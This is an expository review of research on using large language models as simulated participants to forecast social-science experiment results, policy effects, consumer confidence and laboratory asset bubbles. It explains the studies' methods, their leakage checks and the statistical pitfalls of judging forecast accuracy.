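*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test. It used 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers record their plans before collecting data. Preregistration matters because an archive of published successes would contain few treatments that had no effect, so a forecaster could do well by always predicting that the treatment works.

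Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the material that one experimental group had seen, and the survey question, and had it predict that person's answer. They repeated this for many simulated participants in every group. To predict the effect of a treatment, they subtracted the average simulated answer in the comparison group from the average in the treated group. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85.

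GPT-4 might have read about some of the experiments during training, so the researchers separately scored the studies that were still unpublished at the model's cutoff date. The correlation for those was 0.90, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's success. Testing on unpublished studies protects against leakage much better than telling a model to forget what it learned. In 2026 *Nature* published a revised version, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was again high for the unseen studies, and several openly available models also did well.

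The working paper reports that GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters, while the *Nature* version reports that it was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Bickley also notes that GPT-4's predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants, whereas Pew's digital twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans.

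GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments on the same outcome. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that the treatments in a megastudy are all serious attempts at the same goal. If 20 reminders each raise gym attendance by about the same amount, there is little real difference to predict, and chance has more influence on their order.

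### Right order, wrong sizes

Bickley reports that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Such overestimation doesn't lower a correlation, which measures only whether larger predictions go with larger effects. In the invented example below, a simulation predicts how much four messages would raise a vaccination rate.

| Message | Real effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) | Squared error | Squared error of predicting zero |
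|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 25 | 16 |

The simulation ranks the messages perfectly, and its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real effects. Yet its squared errors add up to 54, against 30 for a forecaster who predicts that no message will have any effect. A health department could rely on the simulation if it only wanted to choose the best message. But if each message costs $2 per person, the simulation implies that message D costs about $22 per extra vaccination, when the true figure is $50. A researcher who used the prediction to plan a trial would also recruit only about a fifth of the people needed, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

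A formula shows how much exaggeration a given correlation can withstand. Let $k$ be the typical size of the predictions divided by the typical size of the real effects (both as root mean squares), and let $r$ be their correlation, measured around zero. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, compared with always predicting zero, is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - (k^2 - 2rk + 1) = k(2r - k)$$

Skill is highest, at $r^2$, when $k = r$, so even the best forecaster should make predictions smaller than the real effects. Skill falls to zero when $k = 2r$.

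Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, calculated this skill for 156 comparisons in the archive about which the original researchers had stated hypotheses. GPT-4's correlation was 0.81, but its skill was only 0.10. The formula gives roughly this skill when predictions are 1.56 times as large as the effects. They then shrank the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from all the other studies, which raised the skill to 0.66, almost exactly the square of 0.81.

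GPT-4's predictions therefore contained information about the effects, and a simple correction made them usable. The correction requires results from several similar experiments, which a government rarely has for a new kind of policy. It also may not work for other models. When Shao and colleagues simulated two experiments on climate norms with Claude Sonnet 5.5, an index of the simulated participants' beliefs about norms changed by only 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 among real people, so shrinking the predicted effect would have made it less accurate.

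Shao and colleagues also counted how often a prediction was demonstrably within 0.20 standard deviations of the real effect. GPT-4 passed this test on 58 of the 156 comparisons, and a forecast of no effect passed on 72. A company could therefore advertise 58 successful replications without beating a forecast of no effect. The 16 comparisons where GPT-4 passed and the no-effect forecast failed are more informative. A simulation that ignored the treatments would have produced only 1.58 such cases on average.

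### How well experts do

Experts forecast some experiments much more accurately than others. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had academics forecast the results of 15 treatments in an experiment where online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Some workers earned money for each point, while others received various kinds of encouragement. The average of the academics' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Highly cited professors did no better than their colleagues. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects more accurately than nonexperts did, but were no better at ranking them.

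Experts have done much worse at predicting which treatments will work best in large field trials. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 programs that encouraged 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise. Impartial judges failed to predict which programs would work best. A second megastudy (Milkman et al., 2022) tested 22 flu-shot reminders on Walmart pharmacy patients. The reminders raised vaccination rates by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The most effective one told patients twice that a vaccine was waiting for them, and neither experts nor laypeople had expected it to do best.

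Experts predict the results of some laboratory tasks well but those of some field trials poorly, so a model that matches their accuracy on megastudies may still be a poor guide to which program a government should buy.

A model may also forecast as well as experts without simulating participants. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. One study isn't enough to show whether such direct forecasts are better than those from simulated participants.

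### From stated attitudes to behavior

Most experiments in Hewitt and colleagues' archive measured what people said after reading something. Policies usually aim to change behavior, and the evidence on predicting behavior is less encouraging.

Language models gave moderately good predictions for two broader collections of experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to rerun 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Policymakers often need to know about interactions, such as whether a job-training subsidy helps young workers more than old ones. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), a system correctly predicted the conclusions of published field experiments in economics about 78% of the time, but its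 accuracy was close to zero for 18% of the experiments. Since the experiments were already published, the models' training data may also have included accounts of some of them.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared attitudes and actions directly. Li and Ji used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and participants' actions in a task. Li and Ji compared the models with two ordinary regressions fitted to real participants' answers.

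| Average error, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions but made errors about twice as large on treatment effects. Their errors were largest for action. Belief in climate change correlated with action much more strongly in the simulations than among real people. The correlation was 0.11 among real people, 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation, and 0.75 with a prompt to reason from values to beliefs to behavior. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, simulated attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but simulated actions followed no consistent pattern.

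Tuning a simulation for realism could make its forecasts worse. Li and Ji chose prompts by how closely the simulated answers matched those of people who had received no message, the only data a forecaster has before a trial. The best-matching prompt included examples from similar respondents. With Claude 3 Haiku, it raised the error in the estimated effect on action from 8.4 points to 44.2. The prompt about values and beliefs had the lowest overall error in treatment effects, but this method did not consistently select it.

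Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In new studies, their best model's answers matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. This gain is useful for estimating answers, but Li and Ji's results show that estimates of treatment effects may not improve as much.

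### The Lucas critique

A policy can also change the behavior that a forecaster has learned from. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People's decisions depend partly on the rules they expect to live under, so when a government changes the rules, the old relationship between, say, taxes and spending may no longer hold, however many years of data support it.

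Suppose that households respond to a tax cut by raising their spending by the amount they could keep up forever. The cut starts at $1 a year and shrinks each year to a fraction $\rho$ of its previous size, and the interest rate is $i$. Its total value today is

$$1 + \frac{\rho}{1+i} + \frac{\rho^2}{(1+i)^2} + \dots = \frac{1+i}{1+i-\rho}$$

A sum of money today can support yearly spending of $i/(1+i)$ times that sum, so households raise their spending by

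$$\frac{i}{1+i-\rho}$$

If the interest rate is 5% and past tax cuts faded at $\rho = 0.8$, households spend 20 cents of each dollar they receive from a cut. An economist with perfect data on those cuts would estimate exactly 20 cents. If the government then makes a permanent cut, $\rho$ becomes 1 and households spend the whole dollar. The economist's forecast is then too low by a factor of five, even though households' preferences haven't changed.

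Economists usually respond by modeling the preferences and constraints that a policy doesn't change, then deriving the new behavior from them. People who build simulated populations hope that language models can do this without equations. An agent told that a tax cut is permanent can take this into account, which a regression on past cuts cannot do. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) similarly argue in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* that statistical models extrapolate poorly to new policies, and that language models have absorbed a general understanding of how people decide.

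The business scholar Dokyun Lee doubts this. In a talk summarized in Stafford's *Predicting human behaviour* (2026), Lee describes language models as systems that fit patterns in existing data without capturing the causes behind them. Such a system can fill gaps between the situations in its data, but that gives no reason to trust its predictions outside them. Lee adds that the more novel a policy is, the less data there is to check the forecast against, so simulations are hardest to validate where they would be most useful.

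Hewitt and colleagues' unpublished experiments are some evidence against Lee's view, because GPT-4 predicted results it could not have read. But many of those experiments resembled earlier ones, so GPT-4 may have been filling the kind of gaps Lee accepts it can fill. To settle the question, researchers would need to make a forecast before a real change in the rules, then compare it with both the outcome and a simple model of past behavior.

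The Lucas critique can apply to language models too, because their training text describes how people behaved under past policies. An agent that says it will save most of a tax cut might be reasoning about its future income or repeating what people said about earlier, temporary cuts, and its explanation would sound sensible in either case.

### Paying people to get vaccinated

Two field trials measured the effect of paying people to get a COVID-19 vaccine. One randomized individuals in Sweden, and the other randomized villages in rural Ghana. Both verified vaccinations in administrative records. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four open models. They reserved 60% of each trial for testing. In the test portion, a payment of 200 Swedish kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, and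 a small cash payment in Ghana raised it by 13.3 points.

The open models predicted poorly without data from the trials. As released, their predictions of some groups' vaccination rates were off by as much as 75 points. Training them on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys removed the largest errors, but the four models then estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, with no extra training, estimated 4.2 points, the same as the trial's published result. That result appeared before GPT-4o's training, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data.

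Batistoni and colleagues next trained the open models on a pilot consisting of a fifth of each trial. The predicted vaccination rates for most groups then came within sampling error of the real ones, but the predicted treatment effects were no better than two forecasts that need no language model.

| Root-mean-square error of predicted effects (points) | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
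| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Predicting no effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that chance alone could produce | Up to 3.5 | Up to 14.3 |

All these errors could be due to chance, so the trials can't show whether the models learned anything about the treatments. The Swedish test sample had 4,972 people, which gives an idea of how much data it takes to validate a forecast of a small effect.

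The models mostly reproduced the pilot data. In Ghana, the prompt named each participant's village, and the models memorized which villages had high vaccination rates, which helped little in predicting vaccination in new villages. In Sweden, where the questionnaire asked about attitudes to vaccines, the models learned to predict who would get vaccinated. Their Brier scores were 15–17% better than those from assigning everyone their group's average rate, but a regression on four of the attitude questions improved on the same baseline by 17%.

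Accurate predictions of individuals are also weak evidence that a simulation has estimated a treatment's effect correctly. A probability that is wrong by 5 percentage points adds only $0.05^2$, or 0.0025, to the expected Brier score, so a simulation could miss the whole effect of the Swedish payment and still score almost as well.

The public training data for the OLMo 2 models do not include the Ghanaian trial, but the other models may have been trained on text about it. The simulations did not reliably beat the forecast of no effect, with or without extra training. GPT-4o and the open models, which have at most 32 billion parameters, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models might do better, but proving it would require a larger trial or many trials.

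Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior and Inform Public Health Policy?*, built VacSim, a simulation of vaccine attitudes among 100 agents with demographic traits from census data. The agents exchange views, read news about the disease and respond to public health measures. The researchers adjusted the agents' attitudes to bring the simulation into line with real-world results, so agreement with those results does not test its ability to forecast. Some models still gave answers inconsistent with the agents' demographic profiles. Hou and colleagues describe the work as an early exploration, not definitive guidance for policy.

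### Social digital twins in the pandemic

Koaik and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested their "social digital twins" on COVID-19 restrictions in the United Arab Emirates. These twins are simulated respondents based on invented personas rather than particular people. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ten personas, the date and an index of how strict the restrictions were. For each persona, the model estimated the probability of going to work, using public transit and doing other activities. The real outcomes came from Google's phone location records, as percentage changes in visits from the weeks before the pandemic.

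The raw probabilities were far off, so Koaik and colleagues fitted a line for each type of place:

$$\hat{y}_k = \alpha_k \bar{p}_k + \beta_k$$

Here $\bar{p}_k$ is the personas' average probability for activity $k$, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted change in visits. The researchers estimated $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ on data from April 2020 to March 2021. In tests on dates from October 2021 onward, this step reduced the average error from 78.3 points to 25.8.

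The baseline was gradient boosting, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. It had an average error of 32.5 points, so the simulation was about 21% better overall.

| Type of place | Error of gradient boosting | Error of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
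| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |

The simulation was more accurate than gradient boosting in three categories and less accurate in the other three, and its overall lead comes entirely from workplaces. Averaged over the other five categories, its error is 29.4 points, compared with 24.9 for gradient boosting. Gradient boosting's error of 70 points for workplace visits suggests that it failed badly there, perhaps because it extended a trend from the lockdowns. A simpler baseline, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today, might have avoided this. Koaik and colleagues list this baseline but report no result for it.

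The test outcomes were not used to fit the lines, but Gemini 2.0's training text probably included many accounts of how people behaved as restrictions eased. Google stopped publishing the data in October 2022, well before the model existed. The test was also small, with ten personas on ten dates.

The fitted lines are themselves open to the Lucas critique because they assume that a given change in the personas' answers always corresponds to the same change in visits. If vaccination or fatigue alters how people act on their intentions, the lines will be wrong even if the agents reason perfectly. The same problem affects any simulation that needs past data to convert answers into behavior.

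### SocietyBench

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of how real events unfold. They built timelines of five finished events, including the dispute over TikTok's sale in the United States and the Trump administration's tariff increases. They replaced the names, shifted the dates, and showed forecasters each timeline up to a certain point. The forecasters then gave probabilities for possible later events and predicted the dates of others. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every probability question scores 50.

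GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 75.0, but like most of the other entrants, it forecast outcomes directly. The only social simulation was MiroFish, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

| Forecaster | Probability questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao, asked directly | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| MiroFish, running on Doubao | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| Assuming the past week's pattern continues | 54.2 | Not comparable |
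| Using how often similar events had occurred | 53.8 | Not comparable |

MiroFish beat both simple rules by more than nine points on the probability questions. It did not beat the language model it ran on, so the simulated people did not measurably improve the forecast.

The scoring rule makes the small difference between MiroFish and Doubao hard to interpret. It uses the absolute gap between a probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an average gap of 0.42 by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), but only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Wang, Bian and colleagues also calculated Brier scores for GPT-5.5 and Doubao, but not for MiroFish, and GPT-5.5 kept its lead. The 25,364 probability questions also concern only five events, so one unusual event can affect thousands of answers.

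All five events were over before the test, and the new names and dates were meant to keep models from recognizing them. Before releasing each timeline, the researchers had three language models try to identify the event, and they kept revising the timeline or rejected it if any model confidently named the event. Restoring the real names and dates raised scores on the probability questions by an average of only one point. Memory may have contributed little, or some models may have already recognized the disguised events, since some details, such as a president raising tariffs on most of the world, are hard to disguise.

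*SocietyBench* does not test what would have happened under another policy, although it calls its renamed events "counterfactual social worlds". A model that can predict when a government will announce a tariff may not be able to predict how shoppers will respond to it.

### Policy claims that nobody has checked

Several of the most ambitious policy claims have no outcome beside them at all.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What could test it |
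|---|---|---|
| With looser rules on April 15, 2020, 73% of people in the Emirates would have stayed home instead of 93% (Koaik and colleagues) | The answer moves in the expected direction | Nothing, for that date |
| The same method works for carbon taxes, congestion charges and interest rates (Koaik and colleagues) | One pandemic case | Fuel sales, traffic counts or savings after a real change |
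| Simulated public health measures would reduce vaccine hesitancy (VacSim) | Behavior of the agents | Vaccination rates in places with and without the measure |
| A media campaign would shift opinion by the amount seen in a simulation (SocioVerse2) | A comparison of two simulated populations | Surveys in randomly chosen towns before and after a campaign |

For the lockdown, Koaik and colleagues checked that stricter rules kept more simulated people at home and that this effect leveled off. This check can expose an absurd simulation, but a simulation could pass whether stay-at-home rates rose by 1 point or by 30, as long as the increase leveled off. Passing it therefore doesn't support the 73% figure.

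The other claims are testable, and governments often unintentionally create the conditions for a test. A program provides a comparison group if it reaches some districts a year before others or allocates scarce places by lottery. A forecaster could publish the predicted difference between the districts before the first payments go out, alongside a forecast of no effect and an estimate from past programs. Conditional markets, which pay out only if a government adopts the policy, could supply a competing forecast.

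Even a successful test of this kind would leave out some effects of a national policy. If a few hundred people receive a wage subsidy, employers can hire them without changing what they pay anyone else. But if everyone receives it, wages and prices may change, and people may respond to those changes as well as to the subsidy. Predicting these effects requires simulating the whole economy, including firms and the central bank.

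## Simulated consumers, traders and economies

An economy-wide simulation needs agents that shop, form expectations about prices and jobs, and trade assets much as people do. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. They usually compare simulated shoppers with survey responses, which are easier to match than sales.

### Purchase intentions from free text

Before launching a product, a company often describes it to a few hundred people and asks how likely they are to buy it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Language models match people's answers poorly when they have to reply with a number. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested simulated shoppers on 57 such surveys about ideas for personal care products, which 9,300 people had answered. GPT-4o usually answered 3 and almost never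 1 or 5, whereas most people answered 4 or 5.

The researchers, who work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and for Colgate-Palmolive, then had the model write a short reply as a particular shopper and converted the text into a rating. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This let them measure how close each reply was to five reference statements, one for each rating. If $\gamma_r$ is the reply's similarity to the statement for rating $r$, and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of that rating is essentially

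$$p(r) = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}(\gamma_s - \gamma_{\min})}$$

Here is an invented reply from a shopper who would probably buy the product.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Similarity minus the lowest | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Probability | 0% | 7% | 20% | 40% | 33% |

The average rating is 4.0, but the reply also counts partly as a 3 and partly as a 5, which restores some of the variety lost when each reply is a single number.

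| How GPT-4o's ratings were obtained | Match with the spread of human ratings (1 is identical) | Share of the attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.26 | About 80% |
| Text, which GPT-4o then rated | 0.72 | 85% |
| Text, compared with reference statements | 0.88 | 90% |

The last column shows how well the simulated ratings predicted which products people liked best. Maier and colleagues divided the correlation between simulated and real ratings by the correlation between two halves of the human sample. Like the normalized accuracy of Park and colleagues' twins, this allows for people's own inconsistency. A figure of 90% therefore means 90% of the correlation between the two halves, not a correlation of 0.9.

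Gradient boosting trained on half of the surveys reached only 65% on the other half, so the simulated shoppers captured something about the products that a standard statistical method missed. Personas also helped more here than in most survey tests. Without them, the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 92% to 50%. This is surprising because research cited in *RealCompanion* (2026) found that demographic traits explain only about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people respond. Maier and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed persona rates everything favorably and makes little use of the product description.

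The researchers acknowledge that the method may do worse on new surveys, because they adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys. The products' average ratings hardly differed, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2, so predicting 4.0 for every product would have produced a very small error. The simulated averages varied much more, which makes the method better suited to choosing between product ideas than to predicting their ratings.

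### From surveys to sales

Maier and colleagues had no sales figures because the products were hypothetical. An average of 4 out of 5 means people said they would probably buy almost everything. EY's *How AI simulation accelerates growth in wealth and asset management* cites research in which people said they would pay three times what they paid when real money was involved.

Aaru's simulation of EY's wealth survey covered 53 questions, and Aaru reports an average difference of 7.1 percentage points from the real answers. If that is the average error in the percentage of people choosing each answer, a random sample of about 30 investors or fewer would have been as accurate. Aaru and EY both defend the disagreements by citing the figures on heirs that Aaru's co-founder used, along with a second example.

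| | Survey | Simulation | Industry figures on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heirs who keep their parents' adviser | 82% | 43% | 20–30% |
| Investors with one provider (preferred in the survey and simulation, used in the industry figures) | 69% | 37% | 33% |

The companies give behavioral figures for only these two of the 53 questions, which they chose after seeing the results. The second comparison also mixes preferences with behavior, since someone who uses three advisers may still prefer to have one. For heirs, the industry studies would have given a better forecast than the simulation. The language model may have been trained on those studies too, so its 43% could be a compromise between what people say and what the studies had already found they do.

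Aaru ran the simulation in August 2025 and says it saw no survey results until it had finished. However, EY (2025) had already published some findings on May 20, including that Australian investors were less likely than others to switch wealth managers. These findings could have been in the simulation's data even if Aaru's staff never saw them, though there is no evidence that they were.

Purchase records provide a stricter test. *TwinStore* (Minhyeok Lee, 2026) describes a simulated shop where a model looks at pictures of the shelves and decides what each shopper buys. Using eleven public datasets, Lee compared the simulated receipts with real households' purchases that the simulated shoppers had not been given. The mix of product categories differed from the real one by 0.017 to 0.018 on a measure of divergence, while the households' own purchases varied by 0.012. Repeating each household's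 past purchases would therefore probably have been more accurate. But a shop needs a simulation mainly to predict the effect of a change, such as a higher price. Lee reports that the simulated shoppers' responses to prices fell within the range found in field studies. This is encouraging, but it is not a forecast of any particular shop's sales.

### Consumer confidence

Forecasts of consumer confidence are easier to test because official surveys publish an index every month. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents ConsumerSim, which estimates the American index from about 1,750 simulated households a month. Each household is based on a real person who answered the University of Michigan's survey at least a year earlier.

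The program first changes as few of the households' old answers as possible to make their total match last month's published index. It then shows each household two undated summaries of economic figures and news, one from 30 days before the other. For each of the survey's five questions, the model, answering as that household, judges which summary implies a better outlook and whether the difference is large or small. A large difference gives the household a base probability of 30% of changing its answer, and a small one gives it 2.25%. The researchers chose these rates using data up to 2022. Finally, the program converts the changes into index points:

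$$\text{index}_t = \text{index}_{t-1} + \frac{\sum_{q=1}^{5}\Delta_q}{6.7558}$$

Here $\Delta_q$ is the change in the balance on question $q$, which is the percentage of favorable answers minus the percentage of unfavorable ones. If the balance falls by 3 points on each of the five questions, the index falls by 15/6.7558, or about 2.2 points.

ConsumerSim starts each estimate from the previous month's index, so its correlation with the official index is a poor guide to its accuracy. The correlation over 147 months was 0.975, but repeating the previous month's figure gave 0.967. The errors from January 2023 to September 2026 are more informative because those months came after the period used to set the rates.

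| Root-mean-square error, in each index's own points | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConsumerSim | 3.99 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Best standard statistical forecast | 4.03 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| Last month's figure | 4.27 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| Direct model forecast | 4.42 | Not listed | Not listed |

In the United States, ConsumerSim practically tied with a standard time-series model that uses only past values of the index. Its lead was larger in Europe and Japan, at 13% to 14%.

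Over all 147 months, ConsumerSim also beat a direct forecast from the same language model, with an error of 3.69 points against 4.29. Few other tests show simulated people outperforming the model they run on. Detailed personas don't seem to explain the improvement. When Lin and colleagues removed the description of how the economy affects each household, the error over 41 eventful months rose only from 3.84 to 3.85, although estimates of differences between groups became much worse. Asking the simulated households to rate one month instead of comparing two raised the error to 24.51. But the direct forecast used the same paired summaries, so ConsumerSim's advantage over it may instead come from averaging many judgments and from the rates fitted to past data.

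A simulation could be most useful when confidence changes suddenly, because time-series models react late. In April 2020, when the index fell 17.3 points, ConsumerSim missed by 5.1 points, while the best of the seven other methods missed by 16.7. ConsumerSim was the most accurate of the eight in all six of the largest monthly moves before 2023, but the researchers used those years to set it up. In the four largest moves after that, it came first once, third once and fourth twice.

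ConsumerSim's forecasts may also draw on the language model's recall of past data. When given dates, the model could give past values of the index almost exactly, with a typical error of 0.09 points. With the dates removed, it still identified the exact month 81% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that ConsumerSim did not repeat the model's recall errors, and that its advantage over using last month's figure as the forecast was largest in months whose index the model recalled poorly. These findings are good evidence against simple copying, but the model could still have recalled that confidence collapsed in spring 2020 without recalling the number. Its training text also covered nearly all of the 2023–2026 test period.

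The researchers therefore added a live survey of 1,034 American adults, who answered three times between September and November 2026, after the model's training had ended. To predict the later answers, ConsumerSim used each person's first answers and the public news from before each later interview. During those eight weeks, the Democrats won control of Congress and share prices fell. The simulation predicted well how these events would change the gaps between groups, such as the gap between shareholders and everyone else. Across 14 gaps, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.93, or 0.77 without the three that compared political parties. Predictions for individuals were much weaker, with a correlation of 0.089 after allowing for their first answers.

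Those predictions relied on knowing the news. A forecaster in September would have had to predict the election and the fall in share prices as well as people's reactions to them. ConsumerSim's six-month estimates also relied on later news, because the households kept receiving each new month's news. Those estimates had an error of 6.78 points, compared with 8.45 for repeating the last figure.

### Inflation, professional forecasters and the central bank

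Other researchers have simulated people's expectations about prices and jobs. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, reproduced an experiment on inflation expectations and found treatment effects comparable to those among people, at a thousandth of the cost. They then extended the survey, which covered 2018 to 2023, back to 1990. Nobody ran the experiment in those earlier years, so the extension can't be checked against human answers.

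Simulated expectations tend to be too uniform. In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) found this when they replicated surveys of households and experts. In *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared agents with respondents to the Survey of Consumer Expectations and found that the agents' expectations varied too little and responded too weakly to trends. In a simulated economy, households that underreact to rising prices will spend and save differently from real ones, and those choices affect the next round of the simulation.

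The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for their predictions, which researchers can score against the official figures. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) built personas from participants' characteristics and gave them the economic data available at the time. The simulated forecasts resembled the real ones but were often more accurate, especially at medium and long horizons. Before relying on this result, a forecaster would want to see it repeated for periods after the model's training and compared with forecasts from the model without personas.

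Researchers have also had language models play members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Detecting a modest advantage in Brier score would require 350 decisions, which would take about 44 years because the committee holds only eight scheduled meetings a year. A simulated committee would also have to beat a forecast of no change and the forecasts implied by interest-rate futures prices.

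Some simulations model the whole economy. In *EconAgent* (2024), language-model agents decide how much to work and spend, using their memory of earlier market behavior. The resulting economy looked more realistic than those simulated with rule-based agents, but rule-based models have a better forecasting record. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna et al., 2023) used written rules to simulate Austria's households, firms, banks and government. Its forecasts were competitive with those of standard economic models on data the model had not been fitted to. Researchers who replace the rules with language models should have to show that the forecasts improve, because rules need less computing power and a language model may have already seen the events it is forecasting in its training data.

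### The bubble experiment

Economists have long used laboratory markets to study bubbles, in which prices rise far above what an asset is worth and then crash. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran one of these experiments with people and with language models.

Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash, and the market lasts 30 rounds. In every round, traders submit buy or sell orders and predict future prices, and then the market sets a price. Each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, while cash earns 5% interest. After the last round, the experimenter buys back every share for 14.

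The average dividend is 0.7, which is 5% of 14. At a price of 14, shares and cash offer the same average return, so 14 is the share's fundamental value throughout. If the price climbs to 28, the average dividend is only 2.5% of the price, half the return on cash. But a trader who buys at 28 and expects to sell at 32 in the next round still expects to gain 4.7, including the average dividend, or about 17%. The bubble can grow as long as enough traders expect others to pay more, but they all know that a share will be worth 14 at the end.

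Henning and colleagues ran markets with 20 copies of one model and compared them with 19 human markets. The typical errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

| Traders | Typical gap between price and fundamental value |
|---|---|
| People (average price across markets) | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
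| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |

Some models produced bubbles, but these were much smaller than those in the human markets. Prices in Gemini 1.5 Pro's markets were mostly below 14, which was rare in the human markets. When the researchers mixed all six models, one of three markets had a noticeable bubble, but it peaked lower than those in the human markets.

If the price stays near 14, it never rises high enough to crash. A forecaster who used GPT-4o traders to estimate the chance of a crash would therefore get a figure close to zero, however common crashes are among human traders. An average Brier score would barely reveal the error, because the simulation would score almost as well as a sensible baseline. If crashes happen in 10% of periods, always forecasting 0% scores 0.10, while always forecasting the correct average of 10% scores 0.09.

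Newer models vary more. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a different laboratory market, where six participants predict an asset's price for 50 periods and their predictions determine that price. The asset's fundamental value was 60. Five of six human markets had bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five models also formed bubbles, four of them in every run. Three others, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. The remaining seven formed no bubbles but made other systematic errors.

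More capable models didn't always behave more like people. Saxena and colleagues found that forming a bubble takes enough skill to extrapolate a trend, but the most capable models work out the fundamental value and stay there. The closest match to people was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that showed no sign of familiarity with the original experiment. Its bubbles still took about 7 periods to peak and about 9 to lose half their height, compared with 16 and 3 in human markets. A forecast based on it would have been badly wrong about when a crash would come and how fast prices would fall.

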